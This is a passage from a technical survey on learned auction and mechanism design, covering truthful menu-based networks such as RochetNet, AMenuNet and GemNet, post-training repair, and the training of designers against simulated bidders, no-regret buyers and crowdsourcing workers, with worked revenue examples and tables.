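A truthful auction with one bidder amounts to a price list. RochetNet, a one-bidder network that Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, learns this list directly. Entry k gives the bidder each item with the probabilities in αₖ, at a price βₖ. If she reports values v, she receives the entry with the highest αₖ·v − βₖ. One entry always offers nothing at a price of zero, so if she reports truthfully, she does at least as well as she would by staying out. Her report doesn't change the list, so lying can't get her an entry she prefers to the one she would get by telling the truth.

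Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent showed in 2006 that when one bidder has uniform values for two items, the seller's optimal prices are about 0.667 for either item alone and 0.862 for both, which earn 0.549 on average.

At β = 1, the surcharge auction sells the same item at every price from 0.5 to 1, depending on the bid. If the designer used a menu instead, these prices would be separate entries, and the bidder would always receive the one priced at 0.5. The designer therefore gains nothing by adding the more expensive entries. With the menu, reported and realised revenue are both 0.25, and training needs neither a regret penalty nor a search for lies.

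Training usually approximates the bidder's choice, because gradient methods cannot handle an abrupt switch from one menu entry to another. The simulated bidder picks entries at random, with higher probability for those she prefers. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), which trains menus for advertisers in language models, sets the "temperature" of this choice at 0.03. If a menu offered the same item at 0.50 and 0.51, the simulated bidder would choose the more expensive copy 42 per cent of the time, while a real bidder would always choose the cheaper one. Training can therefore overstate revenue, but the designer can easily correct the figure by recomputing it with exact choices.

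Menus do not guarantee stable training either. In the advertising experiments, the price networks usually converged quickly and then kept oscillating, although the final results were not very sensitive to the training settings. Each network's input is the other bidders' values, so a bidder cannot change her own prices at any point in the oscillation, but when training stops can still affect revenue.

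A finite menu may also be too small. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the optimal auction for several items sometimes needs a very large menu.

### Affine maximisers

With several bidders, the simplest truthful construction starts from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. VCG chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each bidder for the value the others lose because she takes part. VCG can raise little revenue, because a bidder with no close rival pays almost nothing.

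An affine maximiser adds two kinds of adjustable number. Each bidder i has a positive weight wᵢ, and each possible allocation a has a boost c(a). The auction chooses the allocation with the highest score:

Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(a) + c(a)

To compute bidder i's payment, the auction finds the highest score it could reach if it ignored her values, subtracts the part of the chosen allocation's score that does not come from her, and divides the result by wᵢ. Her utility is therefore the chosen allocation's score, computed with her true values, minus an amount she cannot influence, all divided by wᵢ. She does best when the auction picks the allocation that maximizes this score, which it does if she reports her values truthfully. Truthful bidding is optimal for any weights and boosts, so a designer can train them for revenue alone.

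Suppose one item is for sale to two bidders with equal weights, and leaving it unsold has a boost of 0.5. If the bidders value it at 0.9 and 0.7, the first wins and pays 0.7. If the second bidder's value is 0.3 instead, the first still wins but pays 0.5. This is Myerson's optimal auction for uniform values. With several items, adding 0.5 to an allocation's boost for each item it leaves unsold reproduces a separate Myerson auction for each item.

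In 2022, Michael Curry, Tuomas Sandholm and John Dickerson used gradient descent to learn weights, boosts and a list of allocations, which can include lotteries. In 2023, Zhijian Duan and co-authors introduced AMenuNet, which generates all three with a transformer. The list has to be short, and AMenuNet uses 512 allocations by default, although there are about a million (4¹⁰) ways to assign ten items among three bidders.

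The class of affine maximisers is also limited, because it excludes some truthful auctions. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) found that, with three bidders and three items, AMenuNet sometimes gave a bidder an item she valued at zero.

### Menus for several bidders

GemNet uses a more general construction. Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that any truthful auction works as if it gave each bidder a menu that depends only on the others' bids, then assigned her the entry she likes best. Conversely, any auction that works this way is truthful, provided that the bidders' choices never require the same item twice, a condition Wang and colleagues call menu compatibility.

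Suppose a trained network offers a single item to each of two bidders at 0.9 times the other's bid. If they bid 0.9 and 0.85, the first faces a price of 0.765 and the second 0.81, so both accept. The network's apparent revenue is 1.575, even though neither bidder values the item above 0.9.

The seller cannot fix this by tossing a coin. If the first bidder raised her bid to 0.95, the second would face a price of 0.855 and decline, and the first would get the item for certain at 0.765. She would gain by lying because her bid would affect her chance of winning without changing her price.

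GemNet raises prices instead. When the second bidder bids 0.85, he accepts unless the first bids above 0.85/0.9, or about 0.944, so the first bidder's price must be at least 0.944. She values the item at 0.9, so she declines, and the second bidder gets it for 0.81. Her price still depends only on the second bidder's bid, so she has no reason to lie.

GemNet penalises over-allocation during training and gradually increases the penalty's weight, so its objective drifts much as RegretNet's does. But over-allocation is much easier to measure than regret, because the designer only has to count the items that the bidders have chosen. Wang and colleagues select the checkpoint with the highest revenue among those with an over-allocation rate below 0.1 or 0.5 per cent, and then remove the remaining conflicts.

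The removal step places a grid over the possible values. At each grid point, an integer program finds the smallest price changes that make every bidder prefer a feasible entry to any infeasible one. To cover the values between grid points, the program requires a margin between the best entry and the rest. Because there is a known limit on how fast the networks' outputs can change, a large enough margin guarantees that no bidder's choice changes within the region each grid point covers.

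This takes a lot of computation even for two bidders and two items. A grid of 100 by 100 values for each bidder required 10,000 integer programs. At an average of 9,771 seconds each, solving them one after another would have taken about three years. Wang and colleagues reduced the total to about an hour by skipping the 6,473 programs where no conflict existed and simplifying the others. The number of programs still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. Their experiments include up to eight bidders and up to ten items, but none combines eight bidders with ten items.

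### What the restriction costs

The next table gives revenue for auctions with additive, uniform values. The last column shows whichever of RegretNet and RegretFormer performed better, with estimated regret in brackets.

| Auction | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 (0.0005) |
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.31 | 2.437 (0.0015) |
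| 3 bidders, 3 items | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 (0.0018) |
| 3 bidders, 5 items | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 (0.0110) |

In the first three rows, GemNet earns 5 to 11 per cent more than separate Myerson auctions and 1 to 3 per cent more than AMenuNet. Reported revenue is higher still for the untruthful networks, but part of their lead cannot be real, since the reported revenue of 0.908 is above the upper bound of 0.892 from Jiang and colleagues.

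The same bound shows that GemNet's revenue with two bidders and two items is at most 1.8 per cent below the best possible. For three bidders and two items, its revenue of 1.079 is within 3.7 per cent of an upper bound of 1.120. The true losses may be much smaller, because the bounds are not exact. For one bidder and two items, where the optimum is known, the same method gave a bound 1.6 per cent above it, using a grid as fine as the one used for the 0.892 bound.

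GemNet's result for three bidders and five items needs an independent check because its revenue per item rises from 0.558 with three items to 0.625 with five, while AMenuNet's rises only from 0.544 to 0.560. Wang and colleagues give inconsistent figures elsewhere. Their text gives GemNet's revenue as 0.898 for two bidders and two items, which is above the certified bound, and as 1.655 instead of 1.675 for three bidders and three items.

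Baselines can be wrong too. In one of Yao's solved cases, two bidders value each of two items at 7 with probability 0.7 and at 3 otherwise. The optimal revenue is 12.74, which GemNet reaches after its price changes. Wang and colleagues list 10.92 for separate Myerson auctions and 10.29 for AMenuNet. A seller who offers each item at 7 sells it unless both bidders have the low value, and so earns 2 × 7 × (1 − 0.3²) = 12.74. Separate sales are therefore optimal, and the listed Myerson baseline is too low. An affine maximiser can reproduce those sales with a boost of just under 7 for each unsold item, so AMenuNet's shortfall of 19 per cent must come from its training rather than from the limits of affine maximisers.

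A truthful network can also earn less than the optimal revenue when selling a single item. In a test with three bidders and an irregular distribution of values, the most a truthful auction could earn was 2.368 (Myerson's optimum). GemNet earned 2.346 and AMenuNet 2.337. The untruthful network's reported revenue was 2.531, 7 per cent above Myerson's optimum.

### Repair after training

A designer with an approximately truthful auction can try to convert it into an exactly truthful one. One line of work does this for Bayesian incentive compatibility, a weaker form of truthfulness. Constantinos Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg used such a method in 2012, and Yang Cai and co-authors gave a more efficient conversion in 2021. Its revenue loss vanishes as the original auction approaches truthfulness.

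In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the bidder first competes in a VCG auction against simulated copies of herself, whose values are drawn from the same distribution as hers. The prizes are surrogates, which are stand-in reports to submit to the trained auction. Each surrogate is worth what the trained auction would give her on average for submitting it. The trained auction then runs on the surrogates, and she receives her surrogate's items and pays its price. Stating her true values is best for her because the VCG auction already finds her a good surrogate.

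This calculation averages over the other bidders' possible values, so the guarantee depends on the seller knowing their distribution. A bidder who learned her rivals' actual bids might still gain by lying. Vincent Conitzer and co-authors proved a conversion of this kind for RegretNet when values are independent and uniform, again only for Bayesian truthfulness. Wang and colleagues know of no method that turns RegretNet's small average regret into dominant-strategy truthfulness.

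For a single item, repairing the allocation rule can make truthful bidding a dominant strategy. Myerson showed that an allocation rule can be used in a truthful auction exactly when it is monotone, meaning that a winner who raises her bid still wins. Her price is then the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose a network lets a bidder win with bids from 0.6 to 0.7 and above 0.8, but not in between. A bidder who values the item at 0.75 would do better to bid 0.65. Raising the winning threshold to 0.8 removes the gap and makes the auction truthful, but loses some sales.

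*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* automates this for bidders whose values are correlated. For such bidders, awarding the item by a version of Myerson's virtual values gives the highest conceivable revenue but often breaks monotonicity. The researchers train a very small network to imitate that rule, and the imitation smooths over many of the violations. An integer program then searches for any that remain. Further training penalises those it finds, and a final step raises thresholds wherever violations persist.

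In the paper's main comparison, the method's average revenue was only 0.26 per cent below an upper bound that no truthful auction can reach. A RegretNet made exactly truthful with the same techniques was 2.7 per cent below the bound. The researchers kept RegretNet's allocation network, discarded its payment network and computed new payments from the winning thresholds. This repair depends on Myerson's single-item theory, so it doesn't carry over to ten different items, although the researchers extended their method to auctions of identical units where each bidder wants only one.

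### Three bidders and ten items

With ten items and three bidders, selling each item in a separate Myerson auction earns 5.312 with no regret. RegretNet's reported revenue is higher, at 5.54, but *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* measured its regret at 0.00162.

The metric (√P − √R)² can discount reported revenue, P, for regret, R. Its value depends on whether R is the total regret or the average per bidder.

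| Option | Total regret | Discounted revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Myerson auctions | 0 | 5.31 |
| RegretNet, if 0.00162 is the total | 0.00162 | 5.35 |
| RegretNet, if 0.00162 is the average per bidder | 0.00486 | 5.22 |

RegretNet ranks higher only if its total regret is below about 0.0024. It is unclear whether to read the regret figure as a total or as an average over bidders, since Dütting and colleagues use the average in their sampling bound and Ivanov and colleagues set their budget on the total. The discount is also unproved for several bidders, so neither ranking is guaranteed.

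The seller can do better than separate sales by splitting the ten items into two lots of five and selling each lot with AMenuNet's auction for three bidders and five items. Truthful bidding is still best because values are additive and bids for one lot do not affect the other. The two auctions together earn 2 × 2.801, or about 5.60. This is more than RegretNet reports even before any discount, so the choice no longer depends on how regret is averaged.

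The lead over RegretNet is only about 1 per cent, but the seller can check it by running the auction on fresh sampled values, without searching for lies. GemNet is a similar alternative. Three of its three-item auctions and one separate sale would earn about 5.56, or 5.50 using the lower of its two published figures. Two of its five-item auctions would apparently earn 6.25, but that figure relies on the doubtful result of 3.124.

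### What truthfulness leaves open

All these revenue figures depend on the seller knowing the distribution of values. If a seller posts Myerson's price of 0.5 but the bidder's value is really uniform on [0,0.6], the bidder buys only one time in six, and the seller earns an average of 0.083 instead of the 0.15 that a price of 0.3 would bring. The auction is still truthful, so measuring regret would not reveal the mistake. If an auction is truthful only in the Bayesian sense, a wrong distribution can also give bidders a reason to lie.

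Truthfulness in this sense also concerns one bidder at a time. If the three bidders in the ten-item sale agree that only the bidder who values an item most will bid on it, separate Myerson auctions earn 4.38 instead of 5.31. Regret is still zero, because no bidder could gain by lying alone.

The guarantee also does not extend to repeated sales in which bids in one sale affect the rules of later ones. Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.8 each month and faces a posted price of 0.5. Buying twice gains her 0.6. If the seller would respond to a refusal by cutting the price to 0.1, she does better to skip the first month and gain 0.7 in the second, even though each month's sale is truthful when taken alone. Even in a single sale, people sometimes misreport when they would do best by telling the truth.

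Finally, a truthful auction can be designed for the wrong goal. With three bidders whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, Myerson's revenue-maximizing minimum price leaves an item unsold one time in eight, even though someone wanted it. A private seller may accept this for higher revenue, but an airport allocating landing slots may not, in which case it would have to change the objective before training began.

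## Training against simulated bidders and workers

The designer of a truthful auction does not need to predict bids, because bidders do best by bidding their true values. Auction networks can therefore learn from sampled values alone, as Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) point out in *The AI Economist*. A tax planner cannot, because people decide how much to work after they see the tax rates. Comparing two tax schedules therefore requires predicting what people would earn under each. The same problem arises in repeated auctions, where advertisers adjust their bids to past results, and in online piecework, where workers learn how much care is worth taking. In all three cases, the designer trains against a model of the participants and may settle on rules that work only because the model is wrong.

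### A reserve price set against rigid bidders

A seller offers an item to one bidder at a time, and each bidder's value is uniform on [0,1]. The bidder pays her own bid if it reaches a reserve price r, and otherwise gets nothing and pays nothing. In the simulation, bidders always bid 0.8 of their value. They win when that value is at least 1.25r, so the seller's average revenue is

∫ 0.8v dv, from v = 1.25r to v = 1, which comes to 0.4 − 0.625r²

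A reserve above zero only turns bids away, so the designer sets r = 0 and expects revenue of 0.40. Real bidders look at the reserve before bidding. Each bids exactly r if the item is worth at least r to her, so the seller earns r(1 − r) on average, which is zero at r = 0.

The rule that bidders bid 0.8 of their value could even come from good data. When five bidders with uniformly distributed values compete in a first-price auction, each does best to follow this rule if the others do. A model fitted to such auctions would predict their bids exactly but would be useless for predicting the bid of someone with no rivals.

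Now suppose that a share q of the simulated bidders is strategic. The designer maximises

(1 − q)(0.4 − 0.625r²) + q(r − r²)

which is highest at r = q/(1.25 + 0.75q).

| Share of strategic bidders in training | Reserve chosen | Revenue expected | Revenue from real bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.364 | 0.070 |
| 0.2 | 0.143 | 0.334 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.277 | 0.213 |
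| 0.8 | 0.432 | 0.253 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, expected revenue falls while real revenue rises, so a researcher who compared training populations by simulated revenue would pick the worst one. Making only 20 per cent of the training bidders strategic recovers about half of the best possible revenue.

### Kinds of participant model

A rigid simulated bidder follows a fixed rule. Economists have long built simulations from such rules, called agent-based modelling, and they sometimes take the rules from experiments with people. A designer can also fit a more flexible rule to past behaviour. In *Reinforcement Mechanism Design, with Applications to Dynamic Pricing in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2017), a recurrent neural network simulates how advertisers change their bids, and a tree search uses these simulations to choose reserve prices. The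 paper claims dramatic revenue gains in simulations using a Chinese search engine's bidding data, not in live auctions.

Quantal response models describe people who usually choose well but make mistakes. In the common version, a participant picks each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where τ sets the amount of noise. If a bidder could win by bidding 0.5, for a gain of 0.4, or 0.7, for a gain of 0.2, she would choose the higher bid 12 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1. A designer trained on this simulated bidder will produce mechanisms that depend on her mistake.

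No-regret learners adjust to experience. "Regret" here means the gap between the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight and the total the learner actually received, not the gain from misreporting. A no-regret algorithm makes the average gap per round shrink towards zero. One well-known example, multiplicative weights, gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its total payoff so far, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight.

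Some evidence supports this model of bidders. Denis Nekipelov and co-authors found in 2015 that bidding on Microsoft's search engine Bing was largely consistent with no-regret learning. Their test was lenient, because an advertiser passed if any value per click would make its regret small. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes how economists estimate bidders' values by assuming no-regret learning, whereas older methods assumed that bidding had already reached equilibrium.

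Reinforcement-learning agents can also plan ahead. A no-regret learner reacts to past payoffs, whereas an agent trained on its total reward over an episode may accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Such agents are therefore better at finding loopholes in a tax schedule, but they need far more training.

### Training both sides at once

In a second paper with the short title *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a tax planner together with four or ten simulated workers. The workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, which earn 10 to 30 coins each depending on the builder's skill. A worker's utility rises with her coins and falls with her labour. Each tax year the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of 5 percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion tax schedules. The simulation shares the revenue equally among the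 workers.

In each training round, 30 copies of the economy run for 200 steps. The workers' network then receives 40 updates and the planner's receives four, with a smaller step size, so the workers can adapt faster than the taxes change. Faster adaptation is not enough if the simulated agents have trained under only one rule, as the reserve-price example shows. Suppose the bidders have learned to bid 0.2 at a reserve of 0.2, which earns the seller 0.16, but have never met another reserve. If the designer tries 0.3, every bid is still 0.2, nobody wins, and revenue drops to zero. If it tries 0.1, revenue stays at 0.16. The designer gains nothing from either change, although a reserve of 0.5 would earn 0.25 once bidders adjusted. If the bidders had practised with many reserves, they would bid 0.3 as soon as the designer tried that reserve, and revenue would rise to 0.21.

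Zheng and colleagues introduce the workers to taxes gradually. Training starts in an economy without taxes, where the penalty for labour is low at first and then rises, because workers penalised for every move before they can earn anything may learn to do nothing. (The paper gives the length of this phase as 50 million steps in one place and 25 million in another.) A second phase of a billion steps introduces taxes, with a cap on rates that starts at 10 per cent and loosens over 27 million steps. Early in this phase, a bonus for randomness keeps the planner's choices erratic, so that the workers experience many different rates before the planner begins to optimise seriously.

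These devices change the objective during training, as RegretNet's schedule does, but their last scheduled change ends after 50 million steps, or 5 per cent of the way through the second phase. The planner then has a fixed objective for the rest of the run, though the workers continue to adapt.

Zheng and colleagues first checked the method on a one-step economy for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived the optimal tax formula. The planner's tax schedule and welfare closely matched the formula's. In the building economy with four workers, the planner beat the Saez tax by 8 per cent on a welfare measure that favours the poor and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. The baseline was not weak, because they chose the Saez formula's main parameter by searching for the value that gave the best welfare.

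The workers also learned to avoid tax. The planner's schedule taxed middle incomes at higher rates than the brackets just below and above them, and high earners responded by bunching their income into some years. In a simplified schedule, the rate might be zero up to 40 coins, 50 per cent from 40 to 160, and 10 per cent above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 60 each year, or 120 in total. If she earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other, she pays only 76. Bunching cannot save tax when rates always rise with income, and Zheng and colleagues did not observe it under their version of the United States federal schedule.

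A planner trained on workers with fixed yearly incomes would not have encountered this response. This supports the claim that two-level training avoids the Lucas critique, the objection that people's behaviour under old policies may not persist under new ones. But the claim depends on how varied the simulated workers are. They all share a single network, so they differ in skill, location and possessions but not in how they learn or plan. Zheng and colleagues modelled only rational behaviour, and say the results are not ready for use as real policy.

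*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) separates the participants' learning from the designer's more strictly. In the inner loop, participants learn to respond to a fixed mechanism. The outer loop then updates the mechanism based on its performance throughout that learning, including the early mistakes. This is a sensible measure for an institution whose members are always adapting, but it also credits the designer for anything it gains before participants have learned to respond well.

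### When a good fit misleads the designer

The building economy offers a clear case of a statistical estimate that would have misled a planner. The Saez formula sets the tax rate at income z to

τ(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

where G is the weight the planner gives to people earning above z, a describes the shape of the income distribution, and e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to tax. A standard regression on taxes and incomes from the simulation would put e at about 0.87. When Zheng and colleagues tried many values in the formula, welfare was highest at about 3. With G at 0.5 and a at 2, chosen here for illustration, the first figure gives a tax rate of 22 per cent and the second a rate of 8 per cent.

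They attribute much of the mismatch to trade between workers. When the tax on high incomes rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. Prices and sales fall, and the least skilled workers earn less, even though their incomes never reach the taxed bracket. The regression misses this effect because it treats each person's response as independent.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove a general result about this kind of failure in reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, which predicts how good an outcome is. If the model's average error on test data is low enough, the resulting policy cannot be much worse than the best one. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distribution allows a model with that error to produce a very poor policy, mainly because optimisation changes which situations occur.

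The theorem is about reward models, but a participant model plays a similar role when a designer uses it to predict revenue. Suppose a seller set a reserve of 0.5 in 99 per cent of past auctions and zero in the rest. A model predicts revenue correctly at 0.5, but at a reserve of zero it predicts 0.40 when the real revenue is zero. Its average error over those auctions is only 0.004. If revenue at 0.5 is below 0.40, a designer who uses the model to choose between the two reserves will pick zero and earn nothing.

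The model causes this mistake only if it predicts more than 0.25 at a reserve of zero, which requires an average error above 0.0025. If the seller had used a zero reserve only once in a thousand auctions, this threshold would be ten times smaller. A low test error therefore means little unless the designer also knows how often the data include the rules it might choose.

A common precaution is to penalise the designer for moving far from the old rules. If the old reserve was 0.5 and the penalty is (r − 0.5)², a designer trained on rigid bidders chooses about 0.31 and earns 0.213 instead of nothing. The penalty helps here because the old reserve was good. If the old reserve had been zero, the designer would have stayed at zero. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures persist under the regularisation methods commonly used in reinforcement learning.

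### Selling to buyers who learn from past payoffs

A designer can also exploit a participant model that adapts. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) showed that a seller can take nearly all of a buyer's value if the buyer uses a common kind of learning algorithm. They study a single buyer and a seller who can change the auction every round. They note that this is realistic for search advertising, where a company may be the only bidder on its own name while the search engine adjusts the reserve price.

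The result applies to mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose an option whose past record is clearly worse than another's. Let σᵢ be the total payoff option i would have earned so far, and let T be the number of rounds. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if, whenever

σᵢ < σⱼ − γT

for some option j, it chooses option i with probability at most γ. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights qualifies, and so do common versions of EXP3, a related algorithm for learners who see only the payoff of the option they chose.

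In the paper's main example, the buyer's value is 0.25 in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. No fixed price earns the seller more than 0.25 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. The seller instead offers two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing, and a bid of 1 gets the item, free for the first 600 rounds and at a price of 1 after that. The buyer's learning algorithm keeps a separate record for each value.

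| Buyer's value | Gain from bidding 1 while it is free | Gain from bidding 1 at a price of 1 | Last round in which she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,200 |

With a value of 0.5, the buyer loses half a unit on every purchase in the second half, but a bid of 1 still has the best record until her gains from the free rounds run out at the end. With a value of 0.25, those gains run out at round 800. The seller collects 1 per round from round 601 to round 800 and then sells in half of the remaining 400 rounds, for a total of 400.

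The buyer's algorithm has met its low-regret guarantee throughout. With a value of 0.5, she ends with a net gain of zero, the same as if she had always bid 0 or always bid 1, so her regret is zero. Low regret is a proxy for doing well, and the seller has found a way to keep her regret low while leaving her with no gain.

With more bids to choose from, the seller can time the free and expensive periods so that the buyer purchases in every round but gains almost nothing overall. In the example, this raises revenue to nearly 600, the item's full value to the buyer. The seller can fix the whole plan before the first round and does not need to know the distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to several buyers with the same value distribution. This case is harder because the item must also go to whichever buyer values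 it most.

These auctions are unusual because they lead buyers to bid more than the item is worth to them. Overbidding never helps in ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, so a sensible buyer would rule it out. Braverman and colleagues show that a seller can still gain from a mean-based buyer who never overbids by lowering the reserve over time. Suppose a bid of 0.5 always wins, a bid of 0.25 wins only after round 400, and winners pay their bids. A buyer whose value is 1 keeps bidding 0.5 to the end, because the lower bid's total past payoff never overtakes the higher bid's. The seller earns 350, compared with 300 from a fixed price.

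This also happens outside pricing. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) gives a small game in which no fixed strategy earns the stronger player more than zero per round. By playing one action for the first half and another for the second, that player averages about 1 against a mean-based learner. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) argues that the learner in this game need not suffer large regret, so it is "predictable" rather than necessarily exploitable, and that such learners sometimes gain along with their opponents. But small regret does not guarantee a good outcome, since the buyer in the pricing example had no regret and still ended with nothing at a value of 0.5. The possibility of mutual gain is a better argument, though it cannot apply when a seller takes a buyer's full value.

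These results all prove what a seller could do, but they do not show that a trained designer would discover free-then-expensive pricing by itself. But a designer that maximises revenue over a long run of auctions against multiplicative-weights bidders would score higher if it did.

### Learners that resist exploitation

In the example, the buyer with a value of 0.5 would have done better to copy her own behaviour at 0.25 and stop at round 800. Each time her value was 0.5, she would have gained 0.5 in the first 600 rounds and lost 0.5 in the next 200, so she would have kept a profit. Braverman and colleagues turn this observation into a learning algorithm in which the buyer compares her performance both with each fixed bid and with how she would have played at every lower value.

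If a bidder has no regret about not having acted as though her value were lower, she would not have gained by reporting that lower value. Her purchases and payments over the whole run then satisfy the same conditions as in a truthful auction, apart from an error that becomes negligible per round, so the seller can do no better than charge Myerson's price every time. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) calls a bidding algorithm with this protection strategically robust.

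In *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, Zhao (2026) shows that any no-regret algorithm can have the same protection in single-item auctions if it learns from different feedback. Suppose a buyer with uniform values faces a price c and buys whenever her value is at least θ. If she lowers θ slightly, each extra purchase is worth about θ to her and costs c, so her gain changes at a rate of θ − c. Zhao feeds the algorithm this marginal gain rather than a separate payoff record for each value. Free items then add little to the total gain the algorithm has recorded, because a buyer who accepts at almost any value has a marginal gain near zero. As a result, she soon stops buying when the price jumps to 1.

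Multiplying the marginal loss by the probability of a purchase gives

(c − θ)(1 − θ) = c(1 − θ) − θ(1 − θ)

The right-hand side is the seller's revenue in that round minus the revenue of a posted price of θ, which is never above 0.25. Summed over all rounds, the left-hand side is at most the learner's regret, because the fixed actions used to measure regret include never buying, which scores zero. The seller therefore earns an average of at most 0.25 per round plus a regret term that becomes negligible. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) used a one-bidder version of this identity to protect one particular algorithm. Zhao's result covers several bidders and lets the seller change the auction format every round, provided that higher bids never reduce the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

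Outside auctions, the usual protection for a learner is an algorithm with no swap regret. A learner has swap regret if she would have gained by replacing one action with another every time she played it, for example by bidding 0.4 wherever she had bid 0.6. In a game between one learner and one opponent, a no-regret algorithm leaves the opponent nothing to gain from changing strategy over time if and only if it has no swap regret.

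This equivalence fails with several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers on an online marketplace whose owner can adjust the rules. The owner can manipulate the sellers as a group even when each seller's algorithm has no swap regret. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this, but the sellers must coordinate on them, know one another's payoffs and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient algorithm can give the same guarantee in general games.

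The learning algorithm used for the simulated buyers determines which rules look profitable to a learned designer. In Braverman and colleagues' example, pricing that starts free and then becomes expensive appears to earn 400 when the designer trains on multiplicative-weights buyers. Buyers who compare each price with their value would take the free items and then buy only when the item is worth 1 to them, so the same rules would earn at most 150, half of what a fixed price earns.

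### Paying workers who adapt

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, trained a designer to pay people for labelling data. In their simulation, ten workers label 100 yes-or-no tasks per step. A worker who makes an effort is right 90 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.02 per task, while one who guesses is right half the time at no cost. Nobody knows the correct answers, so a statistical procedure infers them by comparing the workers' labels. Each payment is

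a × (score − 0.5) + b

where the score is the estimated probability that the label is right, b is a base payment, and the designer chooses a at each step from 0.1, 1, 5 and 10.

The designer's reward also depends on an estimate, because nobody can observe the labels' true accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that two popular estimation methods overestimated the accuracy of poor labels by as much as 0.45 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. Their reward for accuracy A is A¹⁰, so mistaking 0.5 for 0.95 would raise the apparent value of worthless labels from 0.001 to 0.60. A designer trained on that estimate could learn to pay workers for guessing. Hu and colleagues wrote a less biased estimator before training the designer.

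They then tested the designer with rational workers, quantal-response workers and workers who learn by multiplicative weights. The table compares its total reward over 28 steps with three benchmarks that they found by trying every combination. The first benchmark keeps a value constant, the second sets that value by the estimated accuracy, and the third can change it every four steps.

| Payment policy | Rational workers | Quantal-response workers | Multiplicative-weights workers |
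|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant a | 27.58 | 21.00 | 11.72 |
| Best rule based on accuracy | 27.64 | 21.01 | 12.30 |
| Best changes every four steps | 27.84 | 21.31 | 17.51 |
| Trained designer | 27.18 | 21.02 | 15.73 |

The first two kinds of worker are an easy test because a constant payment does almost as well as anything else. For rational workers, effort raises the expected score by 0.4, so effort is worthwhile when 0.4a exceeds 0.02. Every value of a that the designer can choose meets that condition when the other workers are diligent and honest.

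With multiplicative-weights workers, the designer earns 34 per cent more than it would with the best constant payment, and this advantage must come from timing. The designer varies payments to suit the way these workers learn, as Braverman and colleagues' seller varies prices. Here both sides may benefit if the varying payments teach workers that effort pays, but we cannot tell from the requester's reward alone whether both do.

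The comparison scores each trained policy only on the type of worker it was trained with. The published figures still allow a rough estimate of how much the score would fall with a different type. Hu and colleagues say that a constant payment is best for rational workers. If a designer trained with rational workers kept the payment constant, it could score at most 11.72 with multiplicative-weights workers, 25 per cent less than the designer trained with those workers.

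More recent work has focused on differences between participants. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* adds a model that infers each participant's hidden skill or preference from past behaviour and uses it to predict their responses. This avoids treating everyone in a varied population as average. But each participant's trait stays fixed, so the method does not by itself prepare the designer for people who change how they learn.

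### Choosing a wider population

The simplest remedy is to train on a mix of participant models. In the reserve-price example, training on equal numbers of rigid and strategic bidders gives a reserve of 0.308. The seller then earns 15 per cent less than the best possible, whether the real bidders all turn out to be rigid or all strategic. Training on one kind alone earns more when the guess is right, but if the seller trains only on rigid bidders and the real ones are all strategic, she earns nothing.

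Mixed training can still fail if the rare participants have too little weight. If 10 per cent of the bidders in training were strategic, the seller would earn 0.070 from a fully strategic population, even though training included many such bidders. The shares in the mixture are part of the objective, so changing them during retraining would change the chosen reserve even if the revenue formula stayed the same.

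With adversarial training, the designer does not have to choose the shares of each kind of bidder. The designer sets the reserve that maximizes revenue from whichever kind brings in less at that reserve. In the example, this reserve is about 0.49, and rigid and strategic bidders both bring in just under 0.25. If the bidders are rigid, the seller gives up 37.5 per cent of the 0.40 she could have earned.

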